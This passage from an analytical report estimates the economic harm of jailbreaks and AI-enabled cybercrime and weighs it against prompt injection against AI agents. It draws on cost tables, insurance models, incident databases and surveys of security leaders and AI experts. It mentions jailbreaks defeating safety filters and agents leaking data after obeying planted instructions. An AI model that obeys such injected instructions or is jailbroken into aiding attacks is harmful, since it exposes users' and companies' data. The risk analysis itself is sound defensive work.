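| Anyone, as open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Approved users only | $0.32 billion |

The $28.6 billion gap between the public service and the filtered one is the closest the paper comes to estimating the cost of jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that always worked would remove the benefit of the filters. But the multipliers behind these rows are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, and so is the division into ten types. They firmly endorse only the conclusion that unrestricted public access adds more than $1 billion a year.

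About $49.7 billion of the estimated $67.9 billion comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing and common malware. By the same method, a model that could never complete a test attack on a company network would still add $49.9 billion. The hacking ability that made Mythos Preview famous therefore accounts for only about $18 billion. An attacker who already has a weaker model would gain at most that much from jailbreaking a stronger one, and less now that an open-weight model has come close to Mythos.

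The calculation could also be too low because it counts the extra attempts that AI makes possible but not any increase in existing attackers' success rate. If the original 80 million phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, phishing would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. The calculation could be too high because it leaves out AI used in defence. If defenders' AI prevented three quarters of the added low-skill harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

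The $893 million that Americans reported losing to AI-enabled fraud in 2025 provides a weak check on the model's answer. The $500 billion estimate is about 30 times the losses from all cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2024. Applying the same ratio to the $893 million gives about $27 billion, which is the same order of magnitude as the model's answer. The check is weak because the $893 million includes scams that would have worked without AI, and the $500 billion includes spending on defence.

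### The missing numbers for injection

None of these models estimates losses from injection. Insurers have the strongest reason to do so, because they have to set a price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes the same kind of calculation, multiplying severity by probability and by how much a customer uses its agents. Severity is the easiest to estimate, because a data breach costs a company much the same whether an employee or an agent causes it. Usage could come from the provider's records. Probability is difficult to estimate, because two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates, depending on their permissions and safeguards.

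Insurers can't yet estimate that probability from past claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) takes its costs from insurance claims for ordinary hacking and from software failures, but treats none of these records as direct evidence of how often agents cause claims. An insurer can estimate the last input of the injection formula from older kinds of loss, but has to guess the others or run tests to estimate them.

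The data on misuse have a similar but smaller gap. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on the number of AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. A search of a public incident database turned up one full match in one period and two in another. Researchers can at least start from decades of ordinary cybercrime and estimate how much AI adds, whereas for injection they would have to start from a handful of confirmed victims.

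### What security leaders and AI experts fear

Without good counts, people often cite surveys. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) is most often relevant here because it compares data leaks with stronger attackers in a single question. The survey covered 804 business leaders in 92 countries, including 105 chief executives and 316 heads of information security, according to BusinessGhana's *Cyber Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats*. When asked which security issue related to generative AI concerned them most, 34% chose data leaks and 29% chose attackers' growing capabilities. A year earlier, attackers' capabilities had led by 47% to 22%.

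This result does not show that leaders worry more about injection than jailbreaks. "Data leaks" also covers an employee who pastes a confidential contract into a chatbot, with no attacker involved. "Adversarial capabilities" covers everything attackers do with AI, jailbroken or not. Some leaders who had injection in mind may instead have chosen "technical security of the AI systems themselves", the choice of 15% of chief executives.

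The lead is also small. Even in a random sample of 804 people, a five-point lead would fall just inside the margin of error. Among chief executives in the World Economic Forum's survey, 30% chose data leaks and 28% chose attackers, a difference of about two people. The change since the previous year is more striking, but it is a change in worry, and the survey does not show that losses changed too.

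Leaders' answers also depend on what else threatens their companies. Chief executives who considered their companies highly resilient ranked AI vulnerabilities as their top cyber risk, while those who considered their companies' resilience insufficient ranked them fourth, behind fraud, ransomware and ordinary software flaws. If a company still loses money to fake invoices, its email assistant may well be a lesser problem. The survey would measure actual risk better if security chiefs also reported how many planted instructions they had found and what the successful ones had cost.

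AI specialists ranked the risks differently. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts saw each other's anonymous answers and could revise their own. They rated 24 risks, including "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers misuse, and security vulnerabilities in AI systems, which would include injection.

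The experts estimated a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if governments and companies took no further precautions. With practical precautions, their estimate fell to 12%. About 26.8% of the experts named weapons and cyberattacks among their three main worries, more than named any other risk. AI security vulnerabilities were not among the five most severe risks or the five most common worries, though the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions.

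These percentages are hard to take literally. The weapons category ranges from states' autonomous weapons to one person misusing a chatbot, so its percentage is a poor measure of the risk from jailbreaks in particular. An expert could reach $100 billion by imagining one disaster or by adding up years of ordinary theft. The experts also rated severity only for risks in their own field, which they may take more seriously than others would. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme events higher odds than practised forecasters do.

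The business leaders' and AI experts' answers may be compatible. A chief executive asked about security thinks mainly of the company's own data, which an agent may leak on any day. The experts were judging harm to the whole world over five years, on a scale that gives catastrophes the highest score, so even an unlikely attack with a weapon could rank above many leaks.
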